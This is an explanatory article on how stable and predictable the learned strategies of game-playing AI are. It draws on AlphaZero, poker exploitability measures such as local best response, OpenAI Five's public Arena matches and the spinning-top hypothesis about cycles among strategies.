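# How stable and predictable are the strategies learned by game-playing AI?

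## What it means for a learned strategy to be stable or predictable

Game-playing AI systems are computer programs that choose moves in games such as chess, Go, poker and StarCraft. In older programs, people wrote much of the strategy by hand. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions by features that human grandmasters had helped to design. Many later systems learn their strategies from experience or examples, and nobody has written down what they will do in a given position. People find out by watching them play against particular opponents under particular conditions. A learned strategy is stable to the extent that this play stays the same under other conditions, and predictable to the extent that an observer can tell in advance what the play will be.

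### How a program acquires a strategy

Most of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. The reward can be very sparse. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), a paper on chess programs, it is a single number at the end of the game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training produces a policy, or strategy, which is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation. A policy may put all its probability on one move, so that it always plays that move in that position, or spread the probability over several moves.

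Training also requires an opponent, which self-play supplies. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field's algorithms, training an agent only against its current self may fail or converge slowly because the agent sees little variety. A common remedy is to keep a pool of earlier policies and draw opponents from it.

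*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, learns by playing against itself. It starts with a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers θ, which are set at random. Given a position s, the network returns (p, v) = f_θ(s), where p is a list of move probabilities and v is the expected result. Before each move, the program searches through many simulated continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have turned out well so far, and that it has not yet examined much. It then chooses a move based on how often the search visited each one. After each game, it adjusts θ to bring v closer to the actual result and p closer to the search's distribution of visits. Given only the rules, AlphaZero learned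 to play chess well enough to lose none of 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program.

AlphaZero's network provides a "first glance" at the board, in the words of *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), and search refines it. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament between chess programs in which AlphaZero had an Elo rating of 1777 using only the network's move probabilities and 2470 using the full system with 400 simulations per move. With a gap that size, the stronger version should score about 98% of the points against the weaker one. A claim about "AlphaZero's strategy" is therefore incomplete without the amount of search.

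How random the play is also depends on a setting called the temperature, τ. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, ran 1,600 simulated games per move, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), and in training it chose a move with probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count. At τ = 1, it chooses a move with 800 of the 1,600 visits half the time. As τ approaches zero, the probability that it chooses the most visited move approaches 1. The same trained network can therefore play more or less predictably depending on the temperature.

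Language models instead learn to continue text, so the user describes the game in writing and takes the model's continuation as its move. Ruoss and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 OpenAI model, the full record of the moves so far in standard chess notation. It solved 66.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although nobody had built it for chess. For such a model, the "situation" in the definition of a policy is a string of text, so two different descriptions of the same board count as different situations, and the model may choose a different move in each.

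### Stability as a comparison

Behavioural stability means how little a policy's actions or results change between two stated conditions, so a policy is stable only relative to those conditions. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025), a dissertation on styles of play, separates differences in process from differences in outcome, and each is measured in its own way.

To measure process, one compares action probabilities in the same situations. Lin, Chiu and Wu (2024), in *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games*, describe a way to do this from recordings alone. Take two sets of recorded play, A and B. An encoder sorts the game screens into a limited number of discrete states, so that similar screens count as one situation. In each state that occurs in both sets, the method tallies how often each action followed and computes the distance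 between the two tallies, roughly the effort of turning one distribution into the other. Averaging over the shared situations as they occur in B gives d(A|B), averaging over those in A gives d(B|A), and the final figure is

d(A, B) = ½ d(A|B) + ½ d(B|A).

The basic measure ignores every situation that appears in only one of the two recordings. But players with different styles tend to end up in different situations, and a changed opponent may lead the same player into new ones. A refined version therefore also takes account of how much the two sets of situations overlap. With it, Lin and colleagues could tell which style of play a recording came from with over 90% accuracy, using fewer than 512 pairs of screen and action. Their tests covered two racing games and seven Atari games.

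Win rates, scores and ratings are easier to collect because they require no access to the policy and no matching of situations, but they depend on the other players as well as the agent. The largest chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained, which imitates Stockfish's evaluations and uses no search, had a rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess and 2299 against other programs there. The paper offers three possible explanations for this gap of almost 600 points, none of which involves a change in the policy. Humans resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes escape defeat. Humans and programs on Lichess rarely play each other, so their ratings may not share a scale, in which case the gap might not reflect a difference in how well the network does. Programs may also exploit the network's occasional tactical errors more effectively.

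Conversely, very different strategies can produce the same results, so equal results against one opponent are poor evidence that two strategies are the same. Suppose one player of rock-paper-scissors picks each move with probability 1/3 and another always plays rock. Half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities is 2/3, on a scale from 0 to 1, so their strategies are far apart. Both average a score of zero against an opponent who picks at random. Against an opponent who always plays paper, the random player still averages zero, but the rock player loses every round.

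If a policy is random, two batches of its games will differ somewhat even under the same conditions. A difference between conditions therefore counts as instability only if it is larger than the variation within each condition.

### Predictability and its levels

Predictability is relative to whoever does the predicting. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes this precise by fixing a family of predictors F_b, limited by a budget b of data, memory or computing power, and defining unpredictability as the lowest average error that any predictor in the family achieves:

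Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S(p̂, v) ].

Here p̂ is the predictor's probability forecast, v is what actually happens, and S is a penalty for the mismatch, such as the squared error. The paper applies the formula to indicators like success and safety, but it works equally well for moves. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecaster says 0.7 on every toss and still has an average squared error of 0.21, because each toss is random. Someone who knows nothing about the coin and says 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25. The difference between these two errors measures the predictor's skill, so a success rate means little without a simple baseline to compare it with.

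How predictable a strategy is depends as much on the information the forecaster uses as on how random the strategy is. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of a player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors in a fixed order. Each move appears a third of the time, so a forecaster who only counts frequencies guesses right a third of the time, while one who looks at the previous move is always right.

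An observer may try to predict a game-playing system's next move, the result of a game, or a general property of the system's play, such as that it always wins from a winning position.

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) tests how well single moves can be predicted. The researchers took 43 rock-paper-scissors programs from two competitions, mostly hand-written, and trained a neural network on each to predict its next move from the previous twenty rounds. A random guess would be right 33% of the time. The network was right 100% of the time for a program that always plays rock, and between 48% and 94% of the time for the programs that competitors had entered. A network trained on 30 of the programs and tested on games among the others was still right 55.7% of the time, so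 the programs share some habits. In chess, a position has roughly 30 legal moves, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. Small networks in the Ruoss experiments picked Stockfish's preferred move in 57 to 63% of positions, depending on the training target.

Success at one level does not bring success at another. A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each defeats every attempt to guess the next move better than chance. Yet whatever the opponent does, the player wins, draws or loses the round with equal probability, and the expected score is

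⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × (−1) = 0.

In repeated rock-paper-scissors, a player that chooses its moves uniformly at random has an expected score of zero against any opponent, even one that has read its source code. In the Lanctot experiments, such a player averaged 0.00 against the population. Individual match scores vary, with a standard deviation of about 26 points over 1,000 rounds, on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000. However, a random player cannot profit from anyone's mistakes, whereas Greenberg, the best program in the population, averaged 288 points per match. An observer can predict every move of a player that rotates through rock, paper and scissors in a fixed order, but not the result of a match without knowing whether the opponent has spotted the pattern. If the opponent has, the rotating player loses all 1,000 rounds.

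An observer who forecasts a program's results well can still miss general properties of its strategy. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues built was rated 2895 against humans, yet it sometimes failed to finish off won games, which few observers would expect at that rating. Its training data gave every position with a forced checkmate the same value, a 100% chance of winning, whether the mate was three moves away or ten. When several moves all looked certain to win, the network's estimates therefore did not favor the quickest. Because it also had no memory of its earlier moves, it could switch between winning plans until it drew or even lost. The researchers fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move in such positions. Someone who had studied the training data might have foreseen the problem without being able to predict individual moves.

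Sometimes a property follows from the rules of the setting alone. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) gives the example of a novice playing against a powerful chess program, who cannot imagine what it may play but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board.

### Foretelling the win but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explains in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) why results can be easier to predict than moves. He imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak spectator trying to predict either man's next move can only pick the best move he can find himself, so he makes the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player doesn't help him predict moves, but it does lead him to expect the game to end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. Being unsure of the actions but fairly sure of where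 they lead is called Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

The entry *Vinge's Principle* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself, so Deep Blue would not be the stronger player. Yampolskiy (2019) claims to have formally proved a similar statement, that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans.

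A reader of the Arbital entry objected that one could work through Deep Blue's computations with pencil and paper and get every move right. That is true of any deterministic program, and the principle holds only because it concerns prediction without machine aid, which corresponds to a small budget b in the earlier formula. The principle still allows a weaker player to predict many of a stronger player's moves, though a player that could predict all of them would be just as strong. The networks that match Stockfish's choice in about 60% of positions play far worse than Stockfish does. Even the largest of them, with thirty times as many parameters as the small ones, stayed some 400 rating points below the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data.

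Yudkowsky uses a second example to show what a forecast of the result assumes. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you do not know. You cannot predict a single turn, yet you are confident of arriving. That confidence depends on believing that the friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough to get you there, and knows the city. The last belief is about the city as well as the driver. If the same driver, with the same intentions and skill, were in an unfamiliar city, the forecast would no longer be justified.

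Whether a surprising move suggests that you will win or lose therefore depends on what you already know about your opponent's skill. When a stronger player makes a move you did not expect, you have reason to be more confident of losing, because he has probably seen something you missed. A commenter on Yudkowsky's companion essay, *Expected Creative Surprises*, pointed out that you also cannot predict an opponent who moves at random, but the more his moves surprise you, the more confident you become of winning.

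Another reader, commenting on *Belief in Intelligence*, argued that none of this is special to intelligence. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The reader added that predictions about Kasparov rest on his track record. This seems right, but a track record supports a forecast only as far as the new conditions resemble the ones it came from. For example, the thermostat's setting no longer predicts the room's temperature when it is too cold outside for the heating to keep up.

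### The conditions that may change

How well a learned system handles a situation depends largely on its training. Researchers call it distribution shift when a system meets situations that differ in kind or frequency from those it trained on. A new position in chess is not enough to count as a shift, since almost every game soon reaches one that has never occurred before. The networks in the Ruoss study coped well with new positions from ordinary human games played a month after the games in their training data. Positions that such games seldom produce would be a shift.

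The change may come from the opponent. Even when the policy stays fixed, a new opponent can steer the game into different positions and exploit different weaknesses. In cooperative games, where the players share one reward, the change may come from the partner, and an agent that has practised only with copies of itself may depend on habits that a new partner lacks. The game world's map, layout or appearance may also change. Or the game may stay the same while its presentation changes, as when someone describes the same position to a language model in different words.

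Comparing training runs, by contrast, means comparing two policies. Training starts from random numbers and makes random choices along the way, all fixed by a number called the seed. Two runs of the same method, with the same rules and reward but different seeds, may produce different strategies. Lanctot and colleagues averaged the results of their learning algorithms over five seeds, a common precaution. The average describes the method, but a person who plays with or against one of the five agents also needs to know how much the agents differ.

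## Poker: measuring the loss to the worst opponent

Nobody can test a strategy against every possible opponent, but in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins exactly what the other loses, it is enough to find the opponent the strategy does worst against. Its expected result against any other opponent is at least as good. Much of the work on this measurement comes from poker, where players hide their cards and must randomise their play to avoid giving them away.

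### Exploitability and what an equilibrium secures

Write v_i(π_i, π_−i) for player i's expected score when i plays strategy π_i and the opponent plays π_−i. The best response to π_i, written b(π_i), is the opposing strategy that makes this score as low as possible. The game value v_i* is the score that player i can secure by playing optimally. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measure how far a strategy falls short of it:

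δ_i(π_i) = v_i* − v_i(π_i, b(π_i)).

Exploitability is the average of this shortfall over the two seats. The game values cancel in the sum because v_1* = −v_2*, so exploitability equals half the total that the best responders win in the two seats. One can therefore calculate it without knowing the optimal strategy.

Suppose a player chooses rock with probability 0.4, and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each. An opponent who always plays paper earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per round. Always playing rock earns 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and always playing scissors earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Any mixture of the three earns an average of these numbers, so no strategy earns more than 0.1. The value of the game is 0, so the player's exploitability is 0.1 per round. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, but a match against a uniformly random player would not reveal this, because every strategy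 averages 0 against that opponent.

A strategy with zero exploitability belongs to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing alone. If players A and B are at equilibrium, B cannot raise B's expected score by switching strategies, so B cannot lower A's either, because A's score is the negative of B's. A's strategy therefore guarantees at least the game value, which is A's expected score at equilibrium, against every opponent, including one designed to beat it. The two seats in poker are not equally good, but an optimal player who alternates between them cannot lose on average (Schmid, 2021, *Search in Imperfect Information Games*).

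The guarantee concerns the average, so an optimal player can still lose a match through bad cards. It also doesn't ensure large winnings against weak players. Timbers and colleagues matched a near-equilibrium program against a poorly trained agent in Leduc poker, a toy game with one private card each, one public card and two rounds of betting. The program won 0.72 per hand, about 30% of what a best responder could have won. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) studies programs that depart from equilibrium play to win more from weak opponents, and therefore reports winnings as a fraction of what a best responder could win. In Leduc, that maximum is 2.375 big blinds (the unit of the stakes) per hand against a random player and 3.208 against one of the paper's scripted bluffers, so a player with a bad habit can lose more than one with no strategy.

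### Local best response

In heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, five public cards appear in stages, and the players bet in four rounds. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise by any amount up to all their remaining chips. Before each hand, one player puts in a compulsory bet called the big blind, and the other puts in half as much. Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb. A player who always folds loses 1,000 mbb when they put in the big blind and 500 when they put in half, an average of 750. Professionals consider a winning margin of 50 mbb sizeable.

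Computing an exact best response requires working through the whole game, because the value of a bet depends on all the cards and bets that may follow. The responder also cannot see the opponent's cards, so it must find the action that does best on average over all the hands the opponent may hold. The calculation is barely feasible in limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet and the game has about 10^14 decision points, while no-limit hold'em has more than 10^160.

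*Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) proposed a substitute that takes little computation, called local best response. The responder must be able to look up how likely the program under test is to take each action with each possible hand.

The responder begins by giving equal probability to every two-card hand the program could hold. A full deck has 1,326 two-card hands, and the responder rules out those that contain its own cards. After each action by the program, the responder multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the program would have acted that way with it, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. If the program always raises with two aces but raises only one time in ten with some weaker hand, a raise makes the aces ten times more likely than before, relative to the weaker hand.

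When its turn comes, the responder looks one action ahead. Let P be the chips in the pot, c the cost of calling, and w the chance of having the better hand at the end, averaged over the hands the program may hold and the public cards still to come. Folding counts as zero, and calling is worth

U(call) = wP − (1 − w)c.

For a raise of a chips, the responder looks up the probability f that the program folds. It then recalculates the chance of winning, w′, against only those hands with which the program would stay in:

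U(raise) = fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + a) − (1 − w′)(c + a)].

Both formulas assume that nobody bets again. With P = 10, c = 2 and w = 0.25, calling is worth 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. If a raise of 10 would make the program fold half the time and w′ is 0.15, raising is worth 5 + 0.5 × (3 − 10.2) = 1.4, so the responder bluffs. The responder's average winnings over many thousands of hands are the estimate of exploitability.

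The estimate is only a lower bound. Local best response plays legal poker, so it cannot win more on average than the best possible opponent, but it may win much less. Lisý and Bowling showed this with a player who always calls. The best response is to wait for all the public cards and then bet everything when ahead, which wins about 50 big blinds per hand with the competition's stack of 200 big blinds. Local best response won 34, because it bet everything as soon as its chance of winning passed one half and sometimes fell behind when later cards were dealt. When the researchers made it wait until the last two rounds to bet, it won 49.

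### What the test found in competition programs

Lisý and Bowling applied the method to four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition (two versions of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean, plus Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016). Fewer than 24 mbb separated the top three in their matches that year. Local best response won more than 3,000 mbb from each of the four programs, so each would lose at least four times as much to its worst opponent as it would by folding every hand.

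The table gives the responder's average winnings in mbb, as collected in *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017). A negative number means the responder lost. Where the responder could bet only in the last two rounds, it checked or called in the first two.

| Program | Fold or call only | Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 56 betting options, last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
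| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 |
| Always fold | 250 | 750 | 750 |

The cause is how the competition programs' designers shrink the game. They group similar hands together and allow only a few bet sizes, which leaves roughly 10^14 situations. The program computes a near-equilibrium for this simplified game and uses it in the real one. It therefore plays all the hands in a group the same way, and it responds to a bet size outside its list as if it were a similar size on the list.

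Lisý and Bowling separated the effects of the two simplifications. Against the 2014 Hyperborean, a responder that used only the bet sizes on the program's own list won 4,789 mbb, no less than it won with 56 options. The unfamiliar bets added nothing, so the grouping of cards accounts for the whole measured loss. Full Cards, an experimental program, distinguishes every hand but considers only folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and going all-in. When limited to those same bets, local best response lost 536 mbb to it, and the true best response wins only 90. Once local best response could bet other amounts, it won 2,403 against the same policy.

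Competition results thus predicted how these programs would do against one another, and gave no warning of what an opponent outside their simplified game could do to them. They may not even have ranked the programs by worst case, since Act1 finished below Slumbot but lost less to the responder. (As both figures are lower bounds, their true order could be different.)

A real opponent, however, cannot look up the program's probabilities and usually wins much less. For *OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020), skilled players wrote a program of fixed rules that beat a later version of Slumbot by 57 mbb per hand over 100,000 hands. That is a good margin by professional standards, but about a seventieth of what local best response won from the 2016 version.

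### DeepStack and the limits of a negative result

DeepStack, a program developed mainly at the University of Alberta, computes a new strategy at each decision instead of storing one for a simplified game. It looks a few actions ahead and uses neural networks to estimate the value of what comes after. Because it starts from the actual cards and pot, it never has to treat an unfamiliar bet as if it were a familiar one.

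Local best response lost at least 350 mbb per hand to DeepStack in every setting that Moravčík and colleagues tried. It lost 602 in a setting that concentrated the betting on the second round, where DeepStack relies most heavily on its networks' estimates. Against 33 professionals, DeepStack won 492 mbb per hand over 44,852 hands, or 486 after a correction for luck. Eleven of them played the full 3,000 hands requested, and DeepStack beat ten of those eleven by a statistically significant margin.

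This does not show that DeepStack's exploitability is low. A responder that loses money gives only a negative lower bound, and exploitability can never be below zero. Such a result can be misleading, as the responder lost to the Full Cards program in two settings but won heavily in a third. It failed to beat DeepStack even in that third setting, which is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the particular weaknesses of the older programs. A best responder that planned several bets ahead might still find other weaknesses. The matches against professionals are a weaker test than they seem, because no player had more than 3,000 hands to find a flaw and none could inspect the strategy.

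There is also a theorem that if the networks' estimates are wrong by less than ε, and the program runs T rounds of calculation at each decision, then exploitability is below k₁ε + k₂/√T, where k₁ and k₂ are constants of the game. But to play at human speed, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes in its lookahead, so the theorem no longer applies.

### Training the best responder

Timbers and colleagues dropped the assumption that nobody bets again and trained a responder instead. Once one player's strategy is fixed, it is part of the other player's environment, so finding the best response becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The responder learns by combining a neural network with search, as AlphaZero does. The opponent's cards are hidden, so each simulated continuation of the game starts by drawing them according to how likely each hand is, given the opponent's strategy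 and past actions. Approximate exploitability uses the same formula as exploitability, but with the responder's winnings in place of the exact best response's.

In small games, one can compare a responder's winnings with the exact maximum. Against a random player in Leduc poker, the best responders win 4.74, added over the two seats. A responder that stored a separate value for each situation won 4.72, and one that used a neural network won 4.07, or 86% of the maximum. The researchers also tested agents that they had trained with a standard learning algorithm, in Leduc and in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice. Against these agents, the network responder won 93% of the maximum in Leduc and 97% in Liar's Dice. The maximums were 4.78 and 1.58, slightly more than against random play (4.74 and 1.56), so training had not made the agents any safer against a worst-case opponent.

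In a large version of hold'em, the researchers compared the trained responder with local best response on simple strategies whose exploitability they could work out by hand. Against random play, the trained responder found 99% of the exact exploitability and local best response found 65%. Against a player who always calls, the trained responder found only 69% and local best response found 99%. The high figure for local best response is expected, because the method assumes that nobody bets again, which is exactly true of this opponent.

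The method also works in games without hidden information. In Go, the responder learned to beat a strong AlphaZero-style program by exploiting how that program handled the end of the game. In chess, it beat an AlphaZero-style program trained for 50,000 updates, but not one trained for 100,000 or more. The researchers attribute this to the responder having nothing to learn from when it never wins. When a responder fails to find a weakness, the cause may therefore be its own training and not the strength of the program.

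For a deterministic chess program, the exact measure would not be very informative anyway. A strong program that loses to one obscure line of play and a program that always resigns both lose every game to their best response, so they are equally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring instead how much training it takes to find the winning line. Such training takes a lot of computation. In Leduc poker, training a responder takes 150 seconds, compared with 30 microseconds for the exact calculation, and the large games required 68 specialised processors running for a day.

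### Programs of 2025 and 2026

The latest results for full no-limit hold'em still rely on local best response. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) trained a program by self-play for four days on a single graphics processor. For each decision, its network produces several bell curves over possible bet sizes and a probability for each curve, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of bets. Training adjusts both the curves and their probabilities. Over 900,000 hands against the current Slumbot, the program won 13.5 mbb per hand with a margin of error of 36.7, so the two are about equal in direct play. Local best response lost 1,623 mbb per hand to the program.

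That is a much larger loss than the responder suffered against DeepStack, which means that one-step planning works less well against the new program, not that the new program is less exploitable. In 2020, local best response lost 336 mbb to an agent that Li and colleagues had trained purely by reinforcement learning. They acknowledged that this did not prove the agent flawless but took it as a sign of low exploitability, which a negative bound cannot establish. Kubíček and colleagues found that a trained responder can also miss the best response, in a smaller game about dividing resources over several turns. Their exploitability estimates for some strategies were negative, which is impossible for the true figure.

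*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker, another bluffing game, at different stages of its training. The researchers trained separate best responders against it at these stages. A player who won every round with a successful bid would score 2 per round. The responders won about 1.0 per round against a version with 10,000 steps of training and about 0.25 against later versions. Self-play made Solly harder to exploit, at least for this kind of responder. Some tests used a three-player game, in which one responder learned while two copies of Solly kept their strategy fixed.

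### Three or more players

With three players, a test of that kind can miss serious weaknesses, and even a perfect equilibrium strategy loses its guarantee. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives a small example. Player 0 chooses to relax or defend. Players 1 and 2 each choose to attack either player 0 or each other. An attack on player 0 takes β points if player 0 is relaxing and nothing if defending. If player 1 attacks player 2 while player 2 attacks player 0, player 1 takes β from player 2, and vice versa. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, neither gains.

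Suppose player 0 relaxes while players 1 and 2 attack each other. Everyone scores zero, and this is an equilibrium. If player 1 attacks player 0 instead, player 1 gains β from player 0 but loses β to player 2, and so has no reason to switch. But player 0 loses β. If players 1 and 2 both attack player 0 instead, each of them gains β and player 0 loses 2β.

In a two-player zero-sum game, B gains exactly what A loses, so if B can't gain by switching strategies, B's switch can't hurt A. With three players, one opponent's switch can move points from player 0 to the other opponent, or two opponents can profit together from a change that neither would make alone. In this game, a single responder trained to maximise its own score would find nothing to gain. Player 0 could have defended and been safe without giving up any points, but the definition of equilibrium does not require it.

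Programs have nevertheless done well at tables with more players. Pluribus, which learned largely by self-play, beat elite professionals at six-player hold'em. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good players keep to a part of the game that behaves almost like a set of separate two-player games, where the two-player guarantee approximately holds. They tested this on three-player Leduc poker, using strategies from repeated runs of a self-play algorithm with different random starting points. A sum of two-player games reproduced the payoffs among these strategies to within 0.009 on average, and no player could gain more than about 0.004 by switching strategies in any of the two-player games. Given these figures, their theorem implies that a strategy can lose at most 2 × 0.004 + 2 × 0.009 = 0.026 per hand against opponents from other runs. The actual losses were smaller.

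This limit applies only to opponents that learned in the same way, not to two players who deliberately try to make a third lose. It also depends on the game. When MacQueen and Wright repeated the experiment with a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the two-player approximation was much worse, and strategies from different runs did badly together.

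## Dota 2 and StarCraft II: results against many different opponents

The poker tests use an opponent built for one particular strategy. Building such an opponent is much harder in large video games, so developers have relied more on results against many opponents. In Dota 2, two teams of five players control characters called heroes, and each team tries to destroy a building called the ancient in the other's base. OpenAI's program for the game, OpenAI Five, chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions at each step, and a game lasted about 20,000 steps.

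### OpenAI Five Arena

OpenAI Five learned by self-play over ten months, with 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones. On 13 April 2019, it beat the reigning world champions, OG, in two straight games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) points out that this result shows great skill but doesn't show that the program can handle everything human players might try. OpenAI therefore let anyone play against it online from 18 to 21 April, in an event called Arena. OpenAI (2019) had announced beforehand that it wanted to learn how far the program is "exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten".

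Visitors to a 2017 tournament played over 1,000 games against OpenAI's earlier program for one-on-one Dota, trying to win by any means. *More on Dota 2* sorts the tricks that worked into three types. In one, the player repeatedly lured the computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, into a chase. The program couldn't handle this because its training had included nothing like it.

In Arena, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. Berner and colleagues counted as wins 3,140 games that its opponents abandoned, some right after choosing heroes. Without those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. That probably understates its win rate, since people often abandon games they are losing.

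Twenty-nine teams beat the program, for a total of 42 losses. One team won ten of those games, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). The other 28 teams therefore shared 32 wins, and at most four of them can have won more than once. (Engadget also reports that three other teams won three games in a row, which cannot be right if the paper's totals are.)

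Luck might explain a single win, but not one team's ten wins. If every team had a 1% chance in every game, the probability of winning ten in a row would be about 1 in 10^20. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the team won. Its players avoided group fights and attacked along separate paths. They killed the program's creeps before the creeps reached the team's base, which made its buildings hard to damage. They also used invisibility to escape, and the program was slow to return and defend its ancient. OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes, so a pattern that worked once could work again.

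The weakness fits what Berner and colleagues observed during training. Early versions of the program sought large group fights and fell behind when opponents avoided them. The final version had learned to gather resources when behind, but it still relied heavily on such fights. Writing after the match against OG, Irpan (2019) correctly expected somebody to find a strategy that the program would handle badly, though he did not know what the strategy would be.

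In GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, stressed how rare such strategies were, saying that nobody had found the easy tricks that defeat hand-programmed bots. This is a fair reading, since fewer than 1% of the teams won a game. But the teams played only 2.3 games each on average, so most of them had little chance to experiment.

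The result can help predict how OpenAI Five would do against the next team to sign up under the same conditions. It is a poor guide to how the program would do against a team that has studied recordings of the ten wins, or against a very different kind of opponent. After Arena, OpenAI used the final version of its training setup to train a second program from scratch, which won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five.

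### What one rating leaves out

Unlike a raw win rate, a rating takes each opponent's strength into account. The Elo system gives each player a number r and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(r_A − r_B)/400)).

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If they all play each other equally often, each wins half of its games, so all three get the same rating. The formula then predicts 50% for every pairing, which is wrong by 20 percentage points each time. More games would not help, because no three ratings can describe a cycle. Given only that A wins 70% against B and B wins 70% against C, the formula would predict that A wins 84% against C, when A actually wins 30%.

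The mix of opponents can even reverse the ranking of two players. In a pool of player A, player B and eight copies of player C, where everyone plays everyone else equally often, B could win 66% of its games and A only 34%. B would then have the higher rating, even if A beats B 70% of the time.

OpenAI tracked its program's progress with a similar system called TrueSkill, using 83 reference agents, most of them earlier versions of OpenAI Five. A rating from such a pool can show that the program is improving on those versions, but it doesn't reflect weaknesses that none of the reference agents exploit.

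### The spinning-top hypothesis

How much this matters depends on how common cycles are. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that they are common among middling players and rare among the best. In the spinning top, height represents a strategy's strength, and the width at each height shows how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, and wide in the middle, where there are many ways to be moderately good. It narrows towards the top, where skill matters more than style.

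The paper proves that long cycles exist in many games. In Go, for example, two programs could use their early moves to signal identity numbers to each other. They would then look up the winner in a shared table, and the loser would resign. Because the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, it can contain a cycle that includes every identity number. On a full-size board, this gives a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. No one trying to win would play like this, so the proof doesn't show that the strategies people or programs actually use form a spinning top.

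The researchers developed a method called Nash clustering to look for the shape in data. They begin with a table of results between many strategies and compute a Nash equilibrium, here a mixture of strategies that no single strategy in the table beats on average. The strategies in this mixture form the first cluster. The researchers remove them and repeat the procedure with the rest until none remain. If there are no cycles, each cluster contains one strategy. Larger clusters indicate more cycling.

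For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A every time, while D beats A but loses to B and C. The equilibrium mixes A, B and C equally. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, D averages

(1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3

against this mixture, so the first cluster is {A, B, C} and the second is {D}. Each cluster as a whole does at least as well as any later cluster, but this is not true of every member, since D beats A. A strategy near the top can therefore still lose to one that is weak overall, as happened to the Go program KataGo. Even if the hypothesis is correct, a high position does not rule out a specialised opponent.

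Czarnecki and colleagues tested the hypothesis on nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, a tiny version of Go and StarCraft II. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 players by running standard search programs at different depths and with different seeds, including some that tried to lose. For StarCraft II, they used agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for that game. The cluster sizes formed a spinning-top shape in all nine games.

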